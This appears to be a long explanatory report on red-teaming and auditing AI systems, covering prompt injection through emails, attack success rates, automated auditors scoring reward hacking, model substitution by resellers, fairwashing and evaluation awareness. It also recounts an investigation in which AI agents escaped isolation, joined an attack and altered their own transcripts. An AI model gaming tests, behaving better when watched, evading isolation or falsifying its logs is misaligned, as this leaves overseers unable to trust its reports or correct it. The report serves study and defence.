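Other faults arise from how a product's parts interact. Suppose an assistant summarizes a user's emails. Language models often can't tell their user's instructions from text in a document they are reading, so a scammer can hide instructions in an email that make the assistant put a malicious link in its summary. A model that refuses to write such a link when a user asks for it directly might still include it here.

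Weaknesses can also combine. In another operation, Microsoft's testers first got a product to reveal its internal functions, then used hidden instructions to make it write a program that called those functions. Running the program extracted users' private data. Someone testing each weakness separately might have rated it as minor.

Testing the whole product can also show that a fault in the model doesn't matter, for example because a filter catches it.

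Outsiders can usually test only the whole product, so it is encouraging that Microsoft's team found simple methods often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that need the model's gradients. But finding the video fault involved scanning the services behind the application, and an outsider who did that without permission would take a much greater legal risk than one who typed questions into a chatbot.

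The evidence comes from a company describing its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies from more than 80 operations, which show what this kind of testing can find but not how often it succeeds or what it missed.

### What a count of successes means

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that made the system fail. If the clinic's testers make 200 attempts and 40 succeed, the rate is 20%. This doesn't mean the chatbot fails one patient in five, because the testers chose inputs they expected to cause trouble and probably made more attempts of the kinds that worked. A less imaginative team might report 5% for the same chatbot.

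The reported failure rate also depends on how a team counts. Suppose each test input causes a failure 2% of the time. A team that tries each input once will report about 2%, while a team that tries each input 50 times and counts it as a failure if any attempt fails will report about 64%, because 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable. A team can still use its own rate to check a fix if it repeats the same inputs and counts the same way.

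To learn how often ordinary people encounter a failure, testers need records of real use or a *field test*. *Reality Check* proposes a field test in which hundreds or thousands of people use the system over several sessions in a protected setting while researchers observe. At the clinic, the red team could discover that vague descriptions of chest pain cause trouble, and a field test could show how often patients describe their pain that vaguely.

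A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the product is safe, because its attempts are not a random sample of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. It adds that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the result.

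Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and two faults are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 2, or 60. Together the teams have found 20, so about 40 remain. This estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the real total is probably higher. The calculation is impossible if neither team finds anything.

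### Automated testers and the context they get

Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to search for misbehavior. In Petri, a common tool, an *auditor* model invents a scenario and converses with the *target*, the model under test. A *judge* model then scores how badly the target misbehaved.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much the scores depend on the material the auditor is given. The targets acted as coding assistants. In one set of tests, the auditor tried to get them to *reward hack*, which here meant using an unintended workaround on a coding task that was impossible to complete properly. Some auditors received no extra material, some received the code of a real software project to make their scenarios more realistic, and others received records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark.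 The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 (least reward hacking) to 10, each based on about 20 conversations.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Real code | Past records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

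When Grok 4.5 audited itself, it scored 1.3 or 9.1 depending on what the auditor had been given to read. When the auditors had no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 with one and 4.8 with the other.

The past records came with a short summary of the benchmark, and Slater and colleagues found that the summary alone produced most of the increase in scores. The auditors apparently gained more from a description of the behaviour than from examples of it. When the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, the past records no longer raised the scores, but real code still lowered them in three of the four pairings. They found no consistent effect of either material on two other behaviours, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who pushes for a bad change to the code.

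It isn't clear why real code lowered the scores. The code may have limited the auditor to a scenario less likely to elicit cheating, or the target may behave better when a task looks real. In the second case, an unrealistic test would exaggerate the problem.

The study covered only coding tasks, with two auditors and two targets. The judges agreed only moderately, and no people checked their work. The study still shows that a score depends on the auditor as well as the target. Slater and colleagues advise researchers to try several auditor models in a pilot before relying on the results.

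The scores matter less if the aim is only to find failures, since a person can read a transcript and confirm that the target cheated. But Petri's auditor invents the tools and files as well as the conversation, so it doesn't test the finished product. Someone still has to reproduce the failure in the product itself.

### Harm that the tests can cause

A successful attack on a live product can affect people outside the test. If the clinic's testers trick the chatbot into cancelling a booking, a real patient may lose an appointment. If a hiring tool selects an invented applicant, that applicant may take an interview slot from a real one.

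Two teams in *Organization Matters* faced this problem. The testers of an AI weather system paused the sensors connected to it and generated false disaster reports. Either could have been dangerous in a service that people already relied on. The testers' managers at first thought the false reports might work as social media promotion, because the team had made them entertaining. The company with the therapy chatbot had users help with testing. When a user showed signs of distress, staff contacted them and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

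Tests also leave records. If testers had sent the hiring tool 200 weak invented applications in women's names last year and it had rejected them all, the file would show 120 of 1,200 women selected, or 10% instead of 12%. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.50 instead of 0.60, and an auditor who trusted the file would overstate how much the tool disadvantages women. If the vendor later retrained the tool on that file, the tool would also learn from the invented applications.

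Testers with the operator's cooperation can avoid most of this by using dummy patients, marking test records for deletion, limiting how fast they send requests, and agreeing on whom to call if something breaks. Covert testers can't mark their inputs, but they can keep a list of them and give it to the operator afterwards. They should also skip any test that would change a stranger's record, even if that leaves a fault unconfirmed.

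Testers can suffer too, because the work may involve reading or viewing large amounts of violent or sexual material. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* said most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Microsoft's team recommends letting testers stop when they need to and giving them mental health support. *Reality Check* says psychological protections should be in place before anyone signs up.

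### When red-teaming comes last

Even well-run tests are less useful when the results arrive too late to change anything. In *Organization Matters*, 11 interviewees said that red-teaming began after the software was built, and four said it happened just before release. At that stage, fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the launch.

One interviewee said that by the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that the defending team should win. He also described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior defending engineers. The weather team's managers eventually ordered it to stop attacking. The testers switched off the monitoring features that the attacks had relied on, but the defenders could not fix the underlying flaw.

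Other companies tested only for what a regulator might check. One tester worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a chatbot repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because regulators would concentrate on the worst.

The researchers recruited 17 interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience. The study can't show how common these pressures are, but it shows how they work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends starting red-teaming much earlier, when a company can still ask whether it needs AI for the job, and continuing until it retires the system.

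A product already on sale has no launch to delay, so the pressure to meet a launch date is weaker. The operator may still resist a finding that requires a redesign. Outside testers don't answer to the operator's managers, but as Feffer and colleagues point out, they usually can't force the operator to act.

### Gaps in reporting and the charge of theatre

Feffer and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the six exercises they reviewed. Most had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Only three published examples of what they found, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave its complete costs. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the company had fixed them. The reviewers wanted reports to name any significant risks that a team knowingly left untested, so that readers could tell whether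 the exercise covered their own use of the model.

Later practice has done more to define the scope of tests than to improve disclosure. Microsoft's method of naming a system, an actor and an impact makes each test specific, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* tells teams to agree on the scenarios and rules before they start. But *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current work still favours risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. In 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues still listed how to standardise the reporting of methods and findings as an open question, and their five case studies don't describe what the team chose not to test. GAO named all four chatbots in its 2026 exercise and described what its investigators obtained, but the evidence of any improvement came from the companies.

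Feffer and colleagues warn that using red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", a show of protection that makes people feel safer than they are. In all six exercises, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they object to companies citing it as proof of safety without saying what they tested or fixed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly calls it a "performative exercise" unless the organization tracks each problem, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new faults.

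Bullwinkel and colleagues reply to a broader scepticism about red-teaming by accepting that no system will ever be completely secure and saying the aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Repeated rounds of testing and fixing can do this, as long as the fixes happen. This is a reasonable answer for scammers and thieves, who can move on to an easier target. It does much less for the clinic's patient with chest pain, who isn't attacking anything and will trigger the fault by accident. To protect such patients, the team has to find the ordinary messages that lead to bad responses, and the clinic has to change what the chatbot does with them.

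Outsiders often can't tell whether a fix has worked. Feffer and colleagues found that most vulnerabilities researchers reported to developers had persisted. One exception was a method of making ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about it and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT to make the method less likely to succeed. It also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack, so anyone testing the fix would have had to break those terms.

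## Checking that the system tested is the one people use

Test results apply only to the system that was tested, which may differ from the one people use. The operator may have changed the system since the test, an upstream supplier may be serving a different model under the same name, or the system may detect testers and behave better for them than for other users.

The hiring tool could have all of these problems at once. Suppose the employer rents it from a vendor whose software sends each application to a language model bought through a reseller. In January an auditor finds that the tool treats men and women alike. By June the developer may have updated the model, the reseller may have switched to a cheaper one, and the vendor may have worked out which applications came from the auditor, all without any change to what the employer sees on screen.

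### Changes after the test

Systems sometimes change while researchers are studying them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook, during which Facebook changed its algorithm without notice. An audit has to remain valid for longer than a study does. New York City, for example, accepts a hiring tool's bias audit as evidence for up to a year.

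Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how well one result lasted. Language models read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, decided whether to invest, and named an amount in euros. Only the founder varied. Facchini used 36 names, three male and three female for each of six groups (white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). Each name was paired with six universities, which were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less famous one in each of the same countries. Each model judged the resulting 216 profiles 25 times, giving 5,400 answers per run.

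Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025, on six in September 2026, and on six again five weeks later, adding five pitches to the original one. The project collected 248,400 answers in total. By the second round, only one of the first four models, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and by the same route. Its name included a date and should always refer to one fixed version. The prompts in the two rounds were identical, character for character.

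The table shows some of the effects for GPT-4.1 on the original pitch. Each figure is the gap between two groups' average investments, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A positive figure means the first group named had the higher average.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university against less famous one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
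| French name against white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Female founder against male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| University in China against one in the U.S. | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain against one in the U.S. | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

An auditor who returned after a year would have found a smaller advantage for elite graduates, about €13,000 instead of €17,000, and no advantage for French names. A joint test of nine such effects showed that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But the 5,400 answers concern only 36 names, and when Facchini treated the name as the unit of analysis, no single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The evidence is therefore stronger for an overall change than for a change in any particular effect.

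The October run was meant to show how much the model varies on its own over a short time. Some of the changes over the year, including those for elite universities and French names, were at least four times as large as the changes over the next five weeks. The changes for female, Latinx and Kurdish founders were either about as large as the five-week changes or less than twice as large, so they may be ordinary variation.

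One repeat run per model is too few to measure that variation, as Facchini acknowledges. The advantage GPT-5.6 Sol gave elite graduates halved in five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. If GPT-4.1 can fluctuate like that, part of its apparent change over the year is noise. Facchini's 2025 records don't include the model name the provider reported serving, and nobody checked how people perceive the 36 names. Facchini settled on the main hypotheses only after collecting the first two rounds of data.

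The case that audits expire is stronger for models that providers replace openly. Elite graduates had an advantage in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five developers, so a finding that these models favour them would have stayed true, but the size and form of the advantage changed. In 2025 DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the others it funded. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. Under a rule based only on the amounts, this change would have counted as an improvement.

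Facchini concludes that a whole class of models may share a bias even though the evidence for it comes from one model on one date. On this view, auditors should test a developer's successive models instead of certifying one. This would help with a bias as widespread as the one favoring elite universities, but not with a fault that only one version has.

### What providers disclose, and what to log

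An auditor could plan around such changes if providers announced them in time. Facchini read the public documents and contracts of five developers and one hosting company in October 2026. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. The companies' stated notice for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice instead of the six they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice before the planned shutdown of GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

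Providers can also change a system without retiring a model. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it disclosed in a changelog. OpenAI states in its documents that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the answers of an unchanged model. Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Someone who had tested in early June whether Fable 5 refuses dangerous requests would have had good reason to test it again.

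To make a later comparison possible, an auditor should save the following for every test, most of which Facchini recommends:

- the model name requested and the name that the provider reports serving, with any version code that comes back with the answer;
- the date, time and settings, such as how much randomness the tester allowed;
- the exact prompt, with a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character), so that a change in the test is not mistaken for a change in the system;
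- the scoring rules, including what the auditor did with answers in the wrong format;
- the full answers as well as the scores.

Facchini wants auditors to run a new audit when the provider changes the system, rather than at fixed intervals. The triggers would be a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed version code. A new filter or new standing instructions should count too. Since providers don't announce every change, it also makes sense to rerun a small set of saved inputs on a schedule. The auditor should run this set several times at the start to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, which Facchini's study did not do. A later run that differs by much more than that is a reason to repeat the whole audit.

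The employer with the rented hiring tool can't do most of this alone, because it may not know which model the vendor uses. It could require the vendor by contract to record the model version for each decision and to announce changes. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids the problem, since it decides when the model changes.

### Another model under the same name

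A reseller that offers many developers' models through one account can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Asking the model its name proves little, because the reseller can add a hidden instruction telling it what to answer. Testers instead look for a *fingerprint*, a pattern of answers that one model gives and others don't.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge, where it keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give another. Questions about common facts can't tell models apart because all models tend to agree on them, and on very obscure facts a model gives a different answer each time. In a test of four models, each one repeated its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers only 44% to 79% of the time.

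The method, Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, has three stages:

1. The tester asks the developer's official version of the model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, such as the boiling points of little-known compounds. The tester puts each question to it again under different settings and keeps only those with consistent answers. The tester can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
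2. The tester asks the official version the remaining questions once more and counts how often it disagrees with its own stored answers. This measures the normal noise.
3. The tester asks the suspect service the same questions, counts the mismatches, and works out whether noise could explain them.

Fang and colleagues had 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the official version gave inconsistent answers to about three of them (1.3%). Because three is a small number to generalize from, the method assumes a noise rate at the top of the plausible range, about 4.4%. At that rate, 16 or more mismatches would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the method flags any service with at least 16. One reseller's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" failed with about 30 mismatches (13.4%), and another's passed with about 12 (5.4%).

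Fang and colleagues tested every swap among 16 models. In 155 of these, the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class, and the method caught all 155. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, or in 28 more that used new questions and a pool that included newer models. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% after 44 checks without one, which matters if the results are used to accuse a company of fraud.

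The method did worse on upgrades, missing 13 of the 85 swaps in which the substitute came from a higher price class. Ten of those misses involved GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. A stronger model knows most of the facts that a weak one gets right, so it gives many of the same answers. The weak models that caused the misses also had few usable questions, which made their results noisier. Fang and colleagues exclude upgrades from their main results because a cheating reseller has no reason to serve a better model than the customer paid for. Auditors have more reason to care about upgrades, because developers regularly replace old models with better ones, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. An operator that wanted to impress an auditor could also answer the audit from a stronger model than its customers get.

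A reseller may also send only some requests to the substitute. In simulations that reused stored answers, asking all the questions twice gave a 95% chance of detection once the diverted share reached 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes, or 22% to 55% for comparable ones. Smaller shares would often go undetected. The simulations assumed that the reseller diverted requests at random, but a reseller that recognised the test questions could send those to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Fang and colleagues made this harder by rewriting the questions in four other formats, including ordinary single questions, and the test still caught all ten swaps they tried in each format. They don't claim protection against a reseller that recognises every question.

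Fang and colleagues then checked 42 models sold by eleven resellers, and 12 failed. Ten of the 12 were Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models checked. This fits a financial motive for cheating, but a failed check shows only that the answers differ from the official version's. At least two of the results were close to the threshold, and they call for independent evidence before drawing conclusions about the cause.

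A tester who keeps the original answers can use the same questions to detect silent updates. All 16 models still matched their original answers after seven weeks. Fang and colleagues checked 11 of them again after about six months. Ten still matched, while the mismatch rate of the other, GLM-5, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. This suggests that most of these names still referred to much the same model. It doesn't contradict Facchini's finding about GPT-4.1, because a new safety filter or a small adjustment could change how a model treats founders without changing its answers about boiling points.

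### Earlier tests for substitution, and their limits

Model equality testing (2024) collects answers from the official service and the suspect one, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance. LLMmap sends eight fixed questions and looks for the closest match to the answers in a library of known models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with a copy of the model that the tester runs. Its test detected when one of five openly available models had been fully replaced by another, but struggled to tell some models from compressed versions that are cheaper to run.

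These tests can also wrongly flag honest services. A reseller or company may legitimately add instructions for customer support or use a different level of randomness, which changes the wording of the answers. Fang and colleagues tried six such set-ups on five models. Model equality testing raised a false alarm in 29 of the 30 honest cases and LLMmap in 19, while their own method raised none. They ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt the older methods to it, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

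*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by allowing for legitimate differences before looking for unusual answers. Its method met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services tested. After a few hundred requests, it detected substitution affecting 10% of requests, a smaller share than Fang and colleagues' method could reliably catch. However, the tester has to score the answers on a local computer, so the method only works for models the tester can run.

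All of these methods help someone who can type any question and has a trustworthy version to compare with. An auditor of the hiring tool meets neither condition. The tool accepts only job applications, so the auditor can't ask it about boiling points, and the vendor may refuse to name the model behind it. The vendor could run the check on its reseller and give the auditor the results, but the auditor would then have to trust the vendor.

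### Operators that recognise the auditor

An operator that knows which queries come from an auditor can answer those well and leave the product as it is. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses the term *fairwashing* for altering a model or its responses during an audit so that the model appears fair. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, compare this to the "Diesel gate" scandal, in which software in Volkswagen's cars lowered their emissions when it detected a test.

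Slack and colleagues built such software for a model in 2020, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts. They paired a biased model with a detector that looked for inputs unlike the model's training data, because an auditor's queries often differ from that data. The detector sent those inputs to a harmless model and all others to the biased one.

A company can achieve much the same by removing problems from the places an auditor is likely to check. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's adverts. Meta reportedly then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts they found. The regulators' searches would then have shown fewer scams, even though Meta had not adopted systematic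 checks of its advertisers.

An audit can greatly underestimate bias if the system recognises audit queries and answers them differently. Suppose that 10% of a system's ordinary answers are biased, but it recognises 90% of audit queries and answers those without bias. The bias would then appear only in the answers to the other 10% of queries, so the auditor would find it in 1% of all answers. Confidence intervals don't account for this error because they cover only sampling error, so even a sample of 100,000 queries would give a precise estimate of 1% instead of 10%.

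An operator that knows the criterion can pass by altering even fewer answers. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum number is the part of the gap that the operator has to hide, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. Suppose an auditor sends the hiring tool 1,000 applications from each sex, the tool's selection rate is eight percentage points higher for men than for women, and the rule allows a gap of five. The vendor has to hide three points, so it can pass by selecting 30 more women, which means falsifying 1.5% of the 2,000 answers.

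An auditor can try to catch this by including queries to which the system's normal answer is already known, perhaps because someone sent them earlier from an ordinary account. If the vendor falsifies 1.5% of its answers and can't tell which queries are checks, 50 checks have about a 53% chance of exposing at least one false answer, and 200 have about a 95% chance. If the system's answers are partly random, a few honest answers would also fail to match, so the auditor would first need to know the normal mismatch rate, as in fingerprinting. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proposes a related check, which compares the operator's answers with cases that the auditor has already labelled correctly. It works only as long as the operator doesn't know which cases the auditor holds.

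### Models that can match their past answers

Sending the same audit queries again may not reveal that an operator has changed its model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers an operator that shows the auditor a fair model and switches to an unfair one after the audit. The only constraint is that the new model must give the same answers to the audit queries.

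That constraint does restrict a simple model. If the hiring tool only adds up points for years of experience and qualifications, its answers to a few hundred well-chosen applications largely determine its answers to the rest. An auditor who knows what type of model it is can pick the queries that leave the least room for its other answers to change.

A very flexible model can learn almost any pattern, such as giving 400 audited applications their old answers while favouring men in all the others. Its answers to the audit queries then don't constrain how it treats other applications. Godinot and colleagues prove that when a model can fit any set of answers, no method of choosing queries protects better than picking them at random. In their experiments on tabular data, such as application records, they also found that models with more capacity to fit data were harder to audit robustly.

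Random queries still measure how the model behaved during the audit, but the result shows that no choice of queries can stop the operator from changing the model later. Auditors can respond by using new queries each time and keeping the old ones only to detect changes the operator isn't trying to hide.

### Why extra information can help a dishonest operator

Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access suggests giving the auditor more information about the system as a solution. Le Merrer and Tredan agree that this makes audits more efficient. But a dishonest operator can fake each fact the auditor relies on, so every added assumption gives the operator another opportunity to deceive.

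One of their examples concerns data. Suppose the vendor gives the auditor a supposedly representative sample of last year's applications. Earlier research they cite found that an operator can select a sample that passes the fairness test and that the auditor can't distinguish from an honest one, even if the auditor knows how the full data is distributed. An auditor who accepts the sample saves a lot of work but may be completely misled. Knowing the type of model also helps an auditor choose queries, as in the 2024 paper, but the auditor has to trust what the operator declares.

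Le Merrer and Tredan therefore want auditors to assume as little as possible about a system and to verify any remaining assumptions by outside means, such as legal procedures for accessing data on the operator's servers. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often operators cheat. It also doesn't show that relying on queries alone is better, since they consider queries easy to manipulate too. Its useful lesson is that auditors should ask how they could detect a false document, sample or set of weights.

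### Models that recognise a test

Fairwashing involves a decision by the operator, but a model can also detect signs of a test and behave differently, even if its developer never intended this. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It may mislead an operator as badly as an outsider, because the company's own tests would also look like tests to the model.

Few measurements are informative about how common it is in practice. Slater and colleagues had judge models score each conversation with a coding assistant for signs that the assistant had noticed the test. Most scores were at the bottom of the scale. This is weak reassurance, because the judges could score only what appeared in the transcript, and an assistant that suspected a test without mentioning it would score just as low.

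They also had the judges rate how realistic each scenario was, from 1 to 10. In most set-ups the ratings were already between 7.4 and 8.7, and giving the auditor real code to work from barely changed them. The exceptions were the two cheating tests run by Grok 4.5, where real code raised realism from 6.8 to 8.3 with one target and from 6.3 to 7.5 with the other. These were also the tests in which real code lowered the cheating scores. If the assistants had been behaving well because they suspected a test, a more realistic scenario should have raised those scores. The reason for the drop is unclear. The judges also agreed very little on realism, which Slater and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of the scores.

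Evaluation awareness and fairwashing look the same from the outside, because in both cases the system does better in tests than in use. The 1% calculation applies to both, but they need different investigations. A vendor that favours the auditor's queries has to identify them somehow, so its software may contain a list of accounts or a rule that sends certain inputs elsewhere. Evaluation awareness involves no such rule, so an inspector who searched the vendor's code would find nothing wrong.

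A test can also differ from ordinary use even if it isn't recognized as a test. A chatbot's programming interface may lack the filters or standing instructions of the app that most people use. Research tools can have this problem too, and Godinot and colleagues point to cases in which the data platforms gave researchers did not match what users saw. Testers can avoid this problem by testing the product people use, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did when they audited ChatGPT Health through its web interface.

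### Making a test hard to recognise

The most direct check is to send the same inputs from an account the operator knows belongs to an auditor and from accounts that look like ordinary users'. If a system gives biased answers 10% of the time but hides 90% of them from auditors, 100 answers from each source would include about one biased answer from the auditor's account and ten from the others. If the system treated both alike, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 100 such tests.

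Accounts used for covert testing must look like those of ordinary users. Twenty accounts created on the same afternoon that all ask about chest pain are easy to link. Accounts with different ages, locations and histories are harder to detect, but they take time to build, and many companies' terms forbid accounts in false names. The inputs matter as much as the accounts. A matched pair of job applications is conspicuous if the two arrive a minute apart. The tester can send them weeks apart from different accounts, but the system may change in between.

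Volunteers could give researchers copies of their own conversations or decisions, which neither an operator nor a model can treat as a test because they come from ordinary use. The volunteers won't be typical of all users, though, and their records may contain private information about themselves and others. With a volunteer's consent, a tester could also make a matched pair by changing one detail of a real request and sending the new version from a similar account.

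Unannounced tests, such as those in which GAO's investigators posed as customers, keep the operator from preparing. But each set of prompts can surprise the operator only once. When OpenAI reran GAO's requests on a newer model, for example, the results couldn't show whether that model was safer or had only learned to refuse those requests. To find out, testers would have to write new requests on the same themes and keep some unpublished for the next round.

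A regulator that can't hide its audit may be able to hide which answers it will use. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the operator must first answer many more queries than the audit needs. The regulator then collects the answers it wants by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching an item from a database without revealing which one. Godinot and colleagues prove that an operator that can't tell which answers count must falsify substantially more of them to hide the same gap, which gives check queries a better chance of exposing the falsification. The protocol needs no change to the model and adds little computation. However, it needs a regulator with the power to impose it, and it covers only the answers given for the audit, so the operator could still serve its customers a different model.

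A regulator with the legal power to inspect logs could close that gap by comparing the answers the auditor received with those ordinary users received in the same week, and checking which model version produced each. An outsider without that power has to rely on fresh queries that look ordinary. But the operator keeps the logs, and Le Merrer and Tredan warn that an operator can fake this sort of information. The regulator can partly check the logs against the auditor's own records. If the auditor saved every query and answer, including those from accounts the operator doesn't know belong to the auditor, the logs should contain the same text at the same times. Any missing or different entries would show that the logs are incomplete or that someone has altered them.

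## Finding harm that has already happened

Comparing logs with an auditor's own records can show that customers get the system the auditor tested, but not whom the system has harmed. Test queries can't show that either, because the tester makes them up and no real user is involved. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT Health gave bad advice about asthma 28 times, but only to the researchers. The audit could not show how many real patients had received the same advice, or had followed it and stayed at home.

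An investigator has to use evidence from an AI system's real use to find the people it has already harmed. That evidence may be in the operator's records, in what later happened to people, in users' complaints, in incident databases or in documents disclosed in court. Each source misses some of the people harmed.

### Decision records and logs

An operator's records usually give the fullest list of people who may have been harmed. The hiring tool's file includes every woman it rejected, even those who never suspected a problem, which is why O'Neil's audits start from such data. But the file omits anyone who gave up halfway through the application form. It may also lack the applicants' sex or race, or the version of the model that made each decision. Nor does it show whether a decision was a mistake.

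Logs are especially useful when an outsider could not have recreated the circumstances that led to harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The records showed that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The records also suggested that the agents wanted to understand how the software that scored their test worked, more than to steal the answers.

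Someone questioning the same models through a customer account could not have discovered this. The behaviour developed over several days among hundreds of agents, many of which had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and it depended on a channel inside OpenAI's own systems.

The logs also had serious weaknesses. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained altered passages, although all the tampering it saw was small. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The three reviewers had far too much data to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

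The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data. They planned a two-day visit, but after they questioned how OpenAI had compiled the datasets and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its investigation was about what the agents did, so it is not a guide to how the attack affected Hugging Face or its users.

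### An audit by outcomes

Records of what later happened to people can show whether a system's decisions were right. Researchers at the University of Michigan relied on such records to audit a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in U.S. hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. The model's developer, Epic Systems, sells the record-keeping software that more than half of U.S. hospitals use.

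Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared scores the model had already calculated with patients' records, without sending it any test queries. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes for 27,697 adult patients at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays, or about 7%.

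The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, at the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total), and only 843 of those alerts, about one in eight, were correct. Checking patients at random would have found sepsis in about one in fifteen.

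Much of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. Epic criticized the findings, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

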